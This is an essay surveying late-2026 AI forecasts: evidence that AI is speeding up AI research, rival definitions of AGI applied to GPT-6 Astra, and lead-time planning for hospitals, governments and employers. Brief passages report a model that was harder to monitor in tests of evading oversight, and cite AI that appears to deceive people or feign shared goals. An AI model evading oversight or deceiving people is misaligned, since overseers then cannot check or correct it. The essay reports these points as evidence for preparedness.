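Nearly all of these methods depend on recent data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The earliest date also comes from a model that had just failed badly. Keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate leaves a small and unusual part of the outcomes that were plausible under the original model. When the group also required the runs to show a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the dates moved later. The forecasters tried to find out why their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

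Others were surprised too. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But a week and a half later, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thought some people were overreacting.

A one-time doubling in the rate of progress would also bring forecast dates forward. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) writes that even if the rate never rises again, reasonable extrapolations suggest superhuman AI as early as 2028 or 2029. Continued acceleration would make 2027 increasingly plausible.

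### Will the loop weaken?

Ramez Naam, who also criticised the use of benchmark time horizons, thinks the feedback loop is much too weak to cause runaway progress. In late September, he estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) that the loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He argued that progress gets harder as it goes on, so developers need exponentially more resources to maintain the same pace.

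The loop sustains itself only if each gain in research speed is at least as large as the increase in the work needed to find the next improvement. Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster, but the next improvement takes 30% more work to find. Each improvement then takes about 8% longer than the one before, even though AI keeps getting better at research.

Naam, writing before METR's assessment, also argued that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. A doubled rate is evidence against the weakest versions of the loop, but it doesn't refute the argument that research gets harder, an effect Cotra's calculation also includes. Even if AI caused the whole doubling, the rate could still fall back as the easy ideas run out.

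Computing power is another possible limit. AI can write the code for an experiment in an afternoon, but the experiment may then have to wait for chips. In June, Anthropic described a scenario in which growth levels off because more computing and data can't replace the judgement of top researchers, or because of shortages of chips and electricity, according to *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. Still, better algorithms can reduce the computing power that experiments need, so faster AI research may itself loosen this limit. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is probably the most important claim in the dispute, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

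People may also slow the loop because they have to review AI's work and choose what to try next. Evidence on how well AI can make that choice is mixed. 智东西 reports that in Anthropic's records of real research, the company's models suggested a better next step than the human did 64% of the time. But on TASTE, the test of judging safety research proposals, the newest models did no better than guessing. Choosing the next experiment in a project may be easier than judging a whole proposal, because the results so far narrow the options.

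A related objection is that real research is messier than the tasks AI does well, and agents at OpenAI still fail most four-to-eight-hour tasks when they work alone. Patel (2026) replies in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI has mastered. Mathematicians care about new concepts and theories, which AI has rarely produced, while AI companies mostly care whether a new method trains a better model. AI can therefore make progress by trying one combination of known ideas after another. Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because researchers had already identified its central idea.

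The comparison with mathematics works well for small experiments, which give a clear score within hours. It is weaker for methods that matter only at full scale, because testing one can take weeks or months of training, while a computer can check a finished proof quickly. The transformer example also benefits from hindsight. A system searching in 2015 would have had to test many ideas besides the ones we now know were worth combining.

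Patel now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as next year. Earlier in 2026, he would have said this was most of a decade away.

### Early dates, late dates and the gap between them

This table combines METR's range for the current rate of progress with the uncertainty about whether that rate will rise. For the late dates, progress stays at 1.3 times the old rate. For the early dates, it starts at three times the old rate, and the rate doubles with each further year's worth of progress.

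| Distance at the old rate | Early date | Late date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 1 year | 4 months | 9 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 6 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| 4 years | 8 months | 37 months | 29 months |
| 8 years | 8 months | 74 months | 66 months |

When AI speeds up AI research, a nearby milestone that would have taken a year at the old rate of progress would arrive in four to nine months, so the early and late estimates are only a few months apart. This applies only to well-specified tasks like the ones METR studied, and the old rate may remain the better guide for messier work.

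Among distant milestones, the late date keeps getting later with distance but the early date hardly changes, so the gap between them grows to several years. The average of the two dates is unlikely on either path. Mowshowitz similarly argues that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can shift dates dramatically.

Published forecasts already differ by about five years. In February, METR's Thomas Kwa used a simplified version of the AI Futures model to estimate when AI would automate 99% of AI research and development. METR's *Notes* (2026) give the result as about 2032. Nine months later, the full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's new estimate, predicted a superhuman AI researcher in February 2027. The two milestones aren't identical, but much of the difference probably comes from the models' different assumptions about how much AI speeds up AI research.

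## What is AI development aiming at, and does it matter that the answer is vague?

Published forecasts for advanced AI also differ because they are about different things. The goal is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers have proposed many tests for it since Alan Turing proposed his in 1950, but none is generally accepted, so two people can both predict "AGI by 2028" and expect very different things to happen.

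### The claims of September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI no longer triggered any contract terms, as it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this as a sign that AGI has become a marketing term. Brockman was vaguer about the date in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He thought AI would cross most people's threshold for AGI with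 Astra, the model before it or the model after it.

Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that "AGI has arrived." He had a commercial reason to make the claim, because OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that it was his second such announcement of the year.

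Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The consultancy Forrester quotes him in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Forrester agrees that Huang's post sounded like marketing, but it thinks Astra does qualify as AGI, though only just, and that critics keep raising the standard for AGI towards superintelligence.

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society, which runs a research conference on AGI, compared Astra with a long list of tests researchers had proposed. It found evidence on several dimensions of general intelligence, but nobody had directly tested Astra on others.

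### What the main definitions require

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition has an obvious practical meaning, but "most" can be measured in different ways. Suppose AI outperforms people at 60% of the tasks in an economy, and those tasks account for 40% of wages. AI would then meet the definition by number of tasks but not by wages. The charter also doesn't exclude physical work, at which AI is much weaker.

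Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale in a 2023 paper, *Levels of AGI*. It separates how broad a system's abilities are from how good it is at them. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, to use an example from Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. For general systems, the levels are:

- **Emerging:** equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
- **Competent:** at least as good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks
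- **Expert:** at least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults
- **Virtuoso:** at least as good as the top 1%
- **Superhuman:** better than everyone

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, memory and perception, and adapt tests designed for people. Each ability contributes at most 10% of the total score, so a model that proves famous theorems gets no more credit for mathematics than one that reaches the required level. A model that is perfect at nine abilities but can't store new memories scores 90%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory storage a particular weakness.

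The AI Futures Project mostly tracks narrower milestones, starting with AI research. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), a "superhuman AI researcher" can fully automate AI research and development, making human researchers obsolete. A "top-human-expert-dominating AI" matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. Artificial superintelligence comes later still, and it surpasses the best humans by twice as much as the best humans surpass the median professional.

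The LEAP forecasting panel needed a definition that could determine whether a forecast came true. The Forecasting Research Institute specified a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. It is compared with how people performed in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as AI helps workers improve.

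### Applying the definitions to GPT-6 Astra

Here is how these definitions roughly apply to Astra, along with an older and much looser one. The older one comes from Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford, who argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

| Definition | Does GPT-6 Astra meet it? |
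|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Yes, and so did the models of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind, "Competent" level | Arguably |
| OpenAI's charter | Probably not |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Unknown, but memory is a likely obstacle |
| LEAP panel | Almost certainly not |
| Superhuman AI researcher | No |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | No |

The "Competent" level is the hardest to judge. Astra is far better than the median skilled adult at mathematics and programming, but the level requires such performance at "most" cognitive tasks. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age in *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that he was very confident Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Such failures would disprove a claim that Astra matches every human ability, but they would be weak evidence against rating it "Competent", because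 that level allows exceptions.

The charter's definition is easier to judge because it requires autonomy. In its follow-up report of 18 November, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help in October, a month after Astra's launch. Astra itself scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional workflows. These figures don't directly compare AI with people, who also fail at some tasks, but a system with such results is unlikely to outperform people at most paid work.

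The website of Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 but not for Astra. GPT-4 and GPT-5 came out about 29 months apart, and a straight line through their scores would reach 100% in early 2029. But two points are a very weak basis for a forecast, and the last abilities to improve may be the hardest.

Astra clearly isn't a superhuman AI researcher, because people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The AI Futures Project's forecasters also don't think such a system exists yet, and in their November 2026 update they moved their dates for it to 2027. Leading models also do poorly at judging safety research proposals, which is evidence that the expert-dominating milestone hasn't been reached either.

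The same model is therefore AGI under one definition, arguably AGI under another, and well short of AGI under several more. Brockman and Walsh could both be right, since each is using his own threshold.

### One benchmark, two scores

A precise test can also give the same model two very different scores. ARC Prize, which created the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark of unfamiliar games, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with one version of the software around the model and 99.9% with another.

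The standard version gives every company's model the same minimal connection to the games, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second version adds two settings that had also helped GPT-5.6 Sol, one that preserves earlier reasoning and one that condenses long sessions. The difference was even larger at Astra's "low" reasoning effort setting, where it scored 17.5% with the standard version and 98.0% with the second.

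Both scores are valid, but the lower one is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while the higher one is a better guide to what customers can get from Astra. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard software, so Astra falls short of its standard for AGI.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On 96% of the game levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person who completed them. But it was much more expensive than human players. The run that scored 99.9% cost nearly $19,000, enough for ARC Prize to pay people to play more than 1,000 games. ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI. It had warned in advance that even a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals.

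The ten-ability score also depends on what counts as part of the system. An AI agent can save notes to a file and read them later. If that counts as long-term memory, current agents may already have a good deal of it, but if new knowledge has to change the model itself, they have much less. Brockman told Stratechery that he considers this a detail, because he cares about whether the system learns and adapts as people would expect. On his view, the software around the model should count.

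### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has had more success with a narrower goal. In October 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that the company would have AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026, according to The Information. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had met the goal.

This is better than a claim about AGI because it had a deadline, it named a kind of work, and OpenAI published data alongside the announcement. Outsiders can therefore argue about specifics, such as how often people had to intervene.

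But OpenAI still chose the goal, interpreted it and judged the result. Its definition of the goal covers well-defined tasks that take up to a few days, but it doesn't specify a success rate or how much human direction is allowed. A system that finished a quarter of its three-day tasks, with frequent human help, could arguably qualify.

The comparison with a human intern is also imprecise. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. That is good evidence that the system is useful, but companies also hire interns to find and train future researchers, and an intern may know much more about the project by the end of the summer.

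OpenAI's next goal is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI describes a system that works under human supervision, while the AI Futures Project's similarly named superhuman AI researcher would make human researchers unnecessary. OpenAI could therefore meet its goal on time while the other milestone was still years away, and a reader who saw only the two names might think one of the forecasts had failed.

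### How wording moves the date

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, provides the clearest evidence that wording matters. It describes an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers and, in a separate question, when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. AI Futures Project notes that the median dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

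An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The researchers' dates for these two milestones should therefore be close together, but they are 69 years apart. Perhaps "every task" made respondents think of a list of separate skills, while "every occupation" made them imagine replacing surgeons, judges and priests. With a gap this large, it would be a mistake to treat either date as the researchers' settled view.

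The survey took place three years ago, and AI has since done things that many researchers expected decades later. The LEAP panel answered a newer question in April and May 2026:

| Who forecast, and when | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |
| Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 | Every cognitive task | 2030 |
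| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | LEAP definition of AGI | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | LEAP definition of AGI | 2047, if before 2100 |

The third row comes from AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Its respondents were mostly newcomers to AI who expected fast progress, so one can't attribute the 20-year gap between them and the LEAP experts to wording. Only the first two rows compare two wordings within a single survey.

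The LEAP dates also assume that AGI will exist before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The median date under that assumption is 2050, which implies only about a 40% chance overall of AGI by then (half of 80%). The experts put the chance by 2065 at 75% under the same assumption, or 60% overall, so the overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. These overall chances are approximate because they combine the medians of separate questions.

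The panel predicted when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after a system first meets the definition. In a footnote, the Forecasting Research Institute describes the milestone differently, as AI exceeding "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile. Even people who define AGI carefully can find it hard to summarise their definition without changing it.

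### Disagreement about purpose

All these definitions describe what AI can do. They don't settle what people should use it for, and better tests wouldn't settle that either.

AI leaders disagreed publicly in November 2026 about whether humans should stay in charge as AI develops. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and that in many cases it should. Axios also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, said humans should stay in charge, though neither named Anthropic.

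Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

Nobody in this dispute needed to know whether Astra was AGI. Even if they all agreed that some future system was better than every human expert, they could still disagree about whether it should set a country's budget. Brockman thinks the AGI era has begun, but he told Stratechery that human judgement, oversight and control are essential "to maintain forever".

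"Human control" can be as vague as "AGI", though. Amodei's distinction is clear for driving a car and for running a government, but less clear for an AI that assigns ambulances to patients. Each assignment is a task, but together they determine how a city rations emergency care.

Brockman gives a milder example from OpenAI's own work. About a month before a deadline, engineers designing a chip had to choose between studying the improvements a model had made and getting more of them. They already knew the design was correct, so they chose more improvements and studied them afterwards. They remained responsible for the chip and could check that it worked, but they accepted many of the model's decisions before understanding them. This was probably a sensible choice, but people could disagree about whether it counts as staying in control.

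Capability affects which purposes are realistic. When Astra launched, Axios reported that OpenAI had found the model harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. If people can't follow what a system is doing, requiring them to approve its decisions may protect them very little. So a gain in capability can make a dispute about purpose more urgent without resolving it.

### Is a forecast of AGI worth anything?

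A forecast of AGI is of little use without a definition of the term. Suppose someone gave a 70% chance to "AGI by the end of 2026". A common way to score forecasts is to square the error, so lower scores are better. A judge who shares Agüera y Arcas's view would say AGI had arrived and score this forecast at 0.09, while a judge who uses the LEAP definition would presumably say it had not and score the forecast at 0.49. Guessing 50% would score 0.25 in either case, so whether the forecast beats that guess depends on the definition.

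Sempere says in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* that concepts like "human-level AGI" take a lot of effort to specify, and reports that a colleague knew of at least five versions of that one. A precise definition can also measure the wrong thing. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this to defining happiness as the number of times a person smiles in a day. If someone had defined AGI in 2024 as a score of 90% on FrontierMath, Astra would now qualify, even if it did badly at everything else.

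One response is to stop using the label "AGI" and forecast milestones such as a superhuman AI researcher. A company that wants to know when AI can replace its programmers doesn't need to know whether that AI is "general". OpenAI and Microsoft's experience supports this view, since they no longer have a contract that depends on AGI. People also don't need to agree about AGI to make good short-range forecasts. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level AI early and those who expected it late predicted the events of 2025 about equally well.

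That finding also suggests that separate milestones don't fully capture how general a system is. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about whether a system with those scores could run a company. Their disagreement is partly about words and partly about whether strong performance on known tasks carries over to unfamiliar ones. Morris and colleagues describe generality as a floor, a level of ability that a system reaches across a broad range of tasks, and think a rising floor can be an early sign of strong new abilities. A list of the best score on each task can't show where the floor is, because different systems may hold the records. For example, a more capable internal model found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and Astra then helped to verify it. AGI Society notes that the combined achievements of several systems aren't evidence of what any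 one of them can do.

A set of varied tasks for a single system avoids both problems. Sempere recommends combining several overlapping questions into an index. Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage did something similar when they chose ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester objects that several of the tasks require something closer to superintelligence than to AGI. That may be true, but critics of the list can at least name the tasks they would remove, which they can't do with Brockman's "spiritual concept".

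## How can anyone prepare without knowing the date or the goal?

People often know how long it would take them to prepare for a capability, even when they can't tell whether it is six months or a year away. This lead time runs from the decision to start a protective measure until the measure works. By comparing lead times with the possible dates, people can make many decisions without a better forecast.

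### Lead time and the latest safe start

Suppose a hospital is worried that attackers will use AI to break into its computers. It thinks they are equally likely to gain this ability in six months or in twelve. The hospital is considering hiring an emergency-response company, which would take three months, moving patient records to a safer system, which would take eight, and replacing its oldest machines, which would take 18.

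| Lead time | Latest start if the capability arrives in 6 months | Latest start if it arrives in 12 months | What to do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | In 3 months | In 9 months | Wait for more news |
| 8 months | 2 months ago | In 4 months | Start |
| 18 months | 12 months ago | 6 months ago | Start, and find a quicker partial substitute |

The hospital should start moving the records now, which would leave it exposed for two months at worst. Waiting six months to see whether the capability had arrived would be worse in both cases, leaving the hospital exposed for eight months if the capability arrived on the early date and two months if it arrived on the late one.

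The replacement machines will be late whatever happens, but they may still be worthwhile because the old ones would otherwise stay vulnerable for years. In the meantime, the hospital could disconnect the old machines from the internet, which would make them less useful but take only a few weeks.

### When another month's delay costs too much

Preparing also costs money, so the hospital should start a measure when the expected loss from one more month's delay exceeds what the delay saves. Suppose each month of exposure costs $100,000 on average, and each month's delay saves $20,000 in running costs. This table shows the expected loss from waiting one more month:

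| Lead time | Arrival certain in 6 months | Arrival certain in 12 months | Equal chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 8 months | $100,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| 18 months | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The hospital should put off the emergency contract and start replacing the machines, whichever column is right. Whether it has six or twelve months changes what it should do today only for measures that take between six and twelve months to complete, such as moving the records.

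Even for the records, the hospital only needs to know whether the chance of the early date is above 20%, not the date itself. That threshold is the $20,000 saving divided by the $100,000 loss. If one forecaster says 40% and another says 80%, the hospital can start work without deciding who is right. But if delay saved $70,000 a month, the break-even chance would be 70%, and the hospital would have to decide which forecaster to believe.

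Estimating the size of the loss may matter more than predicting the date. If the probability that a capability arrives early rises from 50% to 100%, the expected loss only doubles, while an estimate of the damage from a cyberattack could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

Waiting can also bring useful news, but often not much in one month, since a slowdown in AI progress can go unnoticed for half a year. Dividing the work is a better way to gain time. If the first two months of moving the records are cheap planning, the hospital can start planning now and decide about the expensive part later.

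### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a similar choice, but with less agreement about the consequences of delay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities are growing quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

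A UN scientific panel described the same problem in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel isn't an entirely independent source, because its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also led the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the report's team had to publish an interim update to its first edition because a yearly report couldn't keep up.

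Policymakers have made both mistakes before. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, describes how the US government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. The government and the courts later removed the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives antibiotic resistance as an example of acting too late, since people now wish doctors had prescribed antibiotics more sparingly decades ago.

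The dilemma is serious for measures that are slow to put in place and difficult to undo, such as a licensing system for AI developers. It is mild for a measure that a government can easily reverse, and it does not arise for one that the government can complete after the evidence is clear.

The right evidence to wait for also depends on the risk. In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues argue that security measures should start once a model has demonstrated a dangerous capability, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern before anyone can buy it. Help for workers can start when jobs are actually lost, but governments have to set up retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance in advance, and that can take years.

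### Measures worth having on any date

A common argument is that preparing too early is a much smaller mistake than preparing too late. Sarma and colleagues accept part of this argument but point out that it could justify almost any amount of spending. Premature rules can also favour large companies that can afford to comply, and nobody can count the research that such rules discourage.

People can prepare without knowing the date by giving priority to measures that would be useful whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. For governments, these include hiring technical experts, learning to test AI systems, tracking capabilities and setting up forums for international coordination. Better testing would also improve later forecasts.

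But a measure that helps in every case may not help enough in the worst one. Suppose one measure costs $1 million and prevents $2 million of losses whether AI progress is fast or slow. Another also costs $1 million but prevents $10 million of losses if progress is fast and none if it is slow. If fast and slow progress are equally likely, the first measure saves an average of $1 million after costs and the second saves $4 million. A planner who accepts only measures that pay off in every case would reject the better one. Sarma and colleagues also concede that many of their recommended preparations would not be ready in time under the shortest forecasts.

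### The time before a capability spreads

The first AI system with a dangerous capability will probably belong to a company with enormous computing resources, so most attackers won't have it immediately. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time before it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". During it, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. The cost of matching a given capability falls quickly, and Toner says the hardware required often shrinks from a world-class computing cluster to a high-end gaming chip in only a couple of years.

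Defenders could use the buffer to help power companies improve their security and to build new AI-based protection into common software. They could also prepare for biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. Toner, who is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity, offers these as illustrations.

The hospital can use this idea to delay some measures until a leading AI model demonstrates the capability. If attackers get it six months after that, a measure that takes three months can wait, but one that takes eight months would be finished two months late. To gain time, Toner suggests that companies delay the wider release of their most capable models and that forecasters try to give warning before the first demonstration. Two months' warning would be enough for the eight-month measure.

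The buffer may be too short, though. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, partly because companies sell access to their leading models. Toner acknowledges that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving almost no buffer. Very fast progress could bring several such threats at once. The strategy also doesn't address the risk of losing control of a leading AI system, which could arise before the capability spreads.

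### General resilience

Since restrictions can gain only a few months, Kapoor and Narayanan want society to become better at withstanding harm from any source. They point to the early internet, when worms caused billions of dollars of damage. Defenders responded with safer browsers and operating systems, better ways of fixing faults, and rewards for people who reported them. Tools that find software faults on a superhuman scale have been freely available for years, and defenders have used them well.

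Kapoor and Narayanan recommend using AI to test the security of schools, hospitals and power grids, which are less well defended than technology companies. Like Toner, they also support DNA screening. These measures would help against attacks that don't involve AI, so nobody has to predict a capability to justify them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues for adaptation, on the grounds that controlling which AI systems exist becomes harder as the number of developers grows.

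But resilience also takes time to build, perhaps a long time, because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that government efforts so far have been underwhelming, and that the early internet went through a painful period when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

AI Futures Project's more basic objection is that resilience depends on surviving mistakes and learning from them. If attackers and defenders both rely on advanced AI systems that pursue their own goals, society may be unable to defend itself or recover. This is a serious objection to relying on resilience alone, but it doesn't weaken the case for protecting hospitals from ordinary criminals. AI Futures Project also supports many of the other policies that Kapoor and Narayanan favour, including transparency requirements and incident reporting.

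### Commitments tied to a capability

Another way to avoid predicting a date is to agree in advance what to do when a capability appears. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents this as a way to prepare for hard-to-predict risks without slowing technology unnecessarily. Karnofsky (2024) describes the basic form: if an AI model has a certain capability, its developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay the model's release if necessary. Several leading developers have adopted such thresholds.

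The commitment removes the need for a date, but the protections still take time to build. Suppose a protection takes eight months to build and has to be ready when AI can do 40-hour tasks. If time horizons double every three and a half months, they grow almost fivefold in eight months, so work has to start when the horizon reaches about 8 hours. If they double every seven months, work can start at about 18 hours. If the developer committed to start work only at 40 hours, the protection would be eight months late in either case, unless the developer held the model back for that long.

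Sarma and colleagues warn against treating thresholds as automatic "trip wires". The right threshold is hard to choose years ahead, and people may disagree about what it means when AI reaches it. AI has already crossed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and no single one led to a dramatic change in policy. Sarma and colleagues prefer triggers that make people reassess their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating over half of AI research.

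*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, lists conditions for a pause that people might have written in 2020, such as AI that appears to deceive people or pretends to share their goals. It says that AI has since met or nearly met all of them, and concludes that companies should pause. The list suggests that people get used to each new capability and keep moving the point at which they would act. Writing that point down beforehand makes it harder to move unnoticed. Nobody had made these commitments, so the list doesn't show that companies break written promises.

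### From a vague goal to a task and a consequence

A commitment is useless if nobody can tell when its condition is met. If an employer promises to retrain its staff "when AGI arrives", it could already be three years late under one definition and have decades left under another. A reader of *Broad Timelines*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar complaint about milestones such as the point at which "AI could take over from humanity". The reader expects people to argue for years about whether AI has reached that point.

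It is more useful to name a task and what happens if AI does it well or badly. The task determines what to test, and the consequence determines how reliable the AI has to be. For work that nobody checks, a simple break-even rule is:

acceptable error rate = saving per task ÷ cost of an undetected error

If AI saves $5 on each routine letter and a bad letter costs $50, the firm can accept errors in up to 10% of letters. If AI also saves $5 on each insurance payment but a wrong payment costs $2,000, the firm can accept only one error in 400 payments.

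Thresholds for harmful tasks should be much lower, because attackers can keep trying. Suppose an AI agent has a 5% chance of breaking into any one hospital. That success rate would make it very unreliable for ordinary work, but an attacker who used it on 50 hospitals would have a better than 90% chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts were independent.

### How an employer could prepare

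The managers of a 40-person insurance claims department, for example, could list its main tasks and collect 50 past cases of each, with answers that experienced staff have agreed on. Every quarter, they could test the best AI system available to them on these cases, replacing some each time to keep the test fresh.

| Task | Success rate needed | Latest test | Trigger | What happens at the trigger |
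|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | 90% | 94% | Already reached | Staff start using AI drafts |
| Assessing routine claims | 90% | 52% | 60% | Staff begin six months of training in checking AI assessments |
| Settling disputed claims | 98% | 8% | 70% | Managers begin a year-long reorganisation |

The trigger for routine claims is 60% because the company needs nine months' notice. Training takes six months, and with quarterly tests the managers may notice a gain up to three months late. A 90% success rate means odds of 9 to 1. If the odds double every three and a half months, they grow about sixfold in nine months, so training has to start at odds of about 1.5 to 1, or 60%. If they double every seven months, a trigger of 79% would be early enough. The company chooses 60% because training people a few months too early costs little. It can adjust the trigger once it has a year of its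 own results, since its claims may not follow the trend on public benchmarks.

Fifty cases are enough to distinguish 60% accuracy from 90%, but not to prove high reliability. Even if the AI made no errors in 50 cases, its true error rate could be as high as about 6%. To be reasonably sure that it makes fewer than one error in 400 payments, the company would need about 1,200 cases without an error. Until then, a person should approve every payment.

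The company also has to keep people who can tell when the AI is wrong. Experienced staff may lose this skill if they only approve AI assessments, and new staff may never learn it. So everyone assesses a tenth of their claims without AI, and the company later uses those claims in its quarterly tests. Managers also insert known errors into some of the AI's assessments to see whether staff catch them. These practices slow the department a little, but it can keep working if the AI fails or the supplier withdraws it.

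The triggers start training and planning but don't lead directly to redundancies. A test score is enough evidence for a cheap, reversible step. Before cutting jobs, managers should see how the AI performs on live claims, including unusual ones. A new model could also raise the score from 52% to 90% between two tests, leaving no time to train anyone. In that case the company could keep working as before for six months, which would probably cost much less than using an AI that nobody can check.

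Workers can make a similar list of their own tasks and test AI on them every few months. They may learn more from the results than from a forecast for their whole occupation. They might then spend more time on tasks AI does badly, or learn to check its work on the ones it does well. A long qualification is a safer choice if its first few months teach something useful.

Whether a gain in AI capability comes in six months or twelve hardly matters for pupils who won't start work for seven years. Schools can teach the subject knowledge that pupils will need to judge an AI's answer, which is useful whenever the gain comes. Rules about AI in homework take much less time to change, so schools can revise them every term.

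### Plans that pay off within a year

The hospital's new machines would still prevent some attacks if they arrived late, but Nikola Jurkovic, who writes about AI forecasts and safety, worries about a disaster after which late measures would be worthless. In November 2026, Jurkovic estimated that superintelligence might arrive around early 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development, with AI greatly accelerating AI research in 2027. The leading company might not know how to make such systems safe by then. Jurkovic argues that in many such cases, only a pause or a drastic slowdown within the next 6 to 12 months would prevent a catastrophe.

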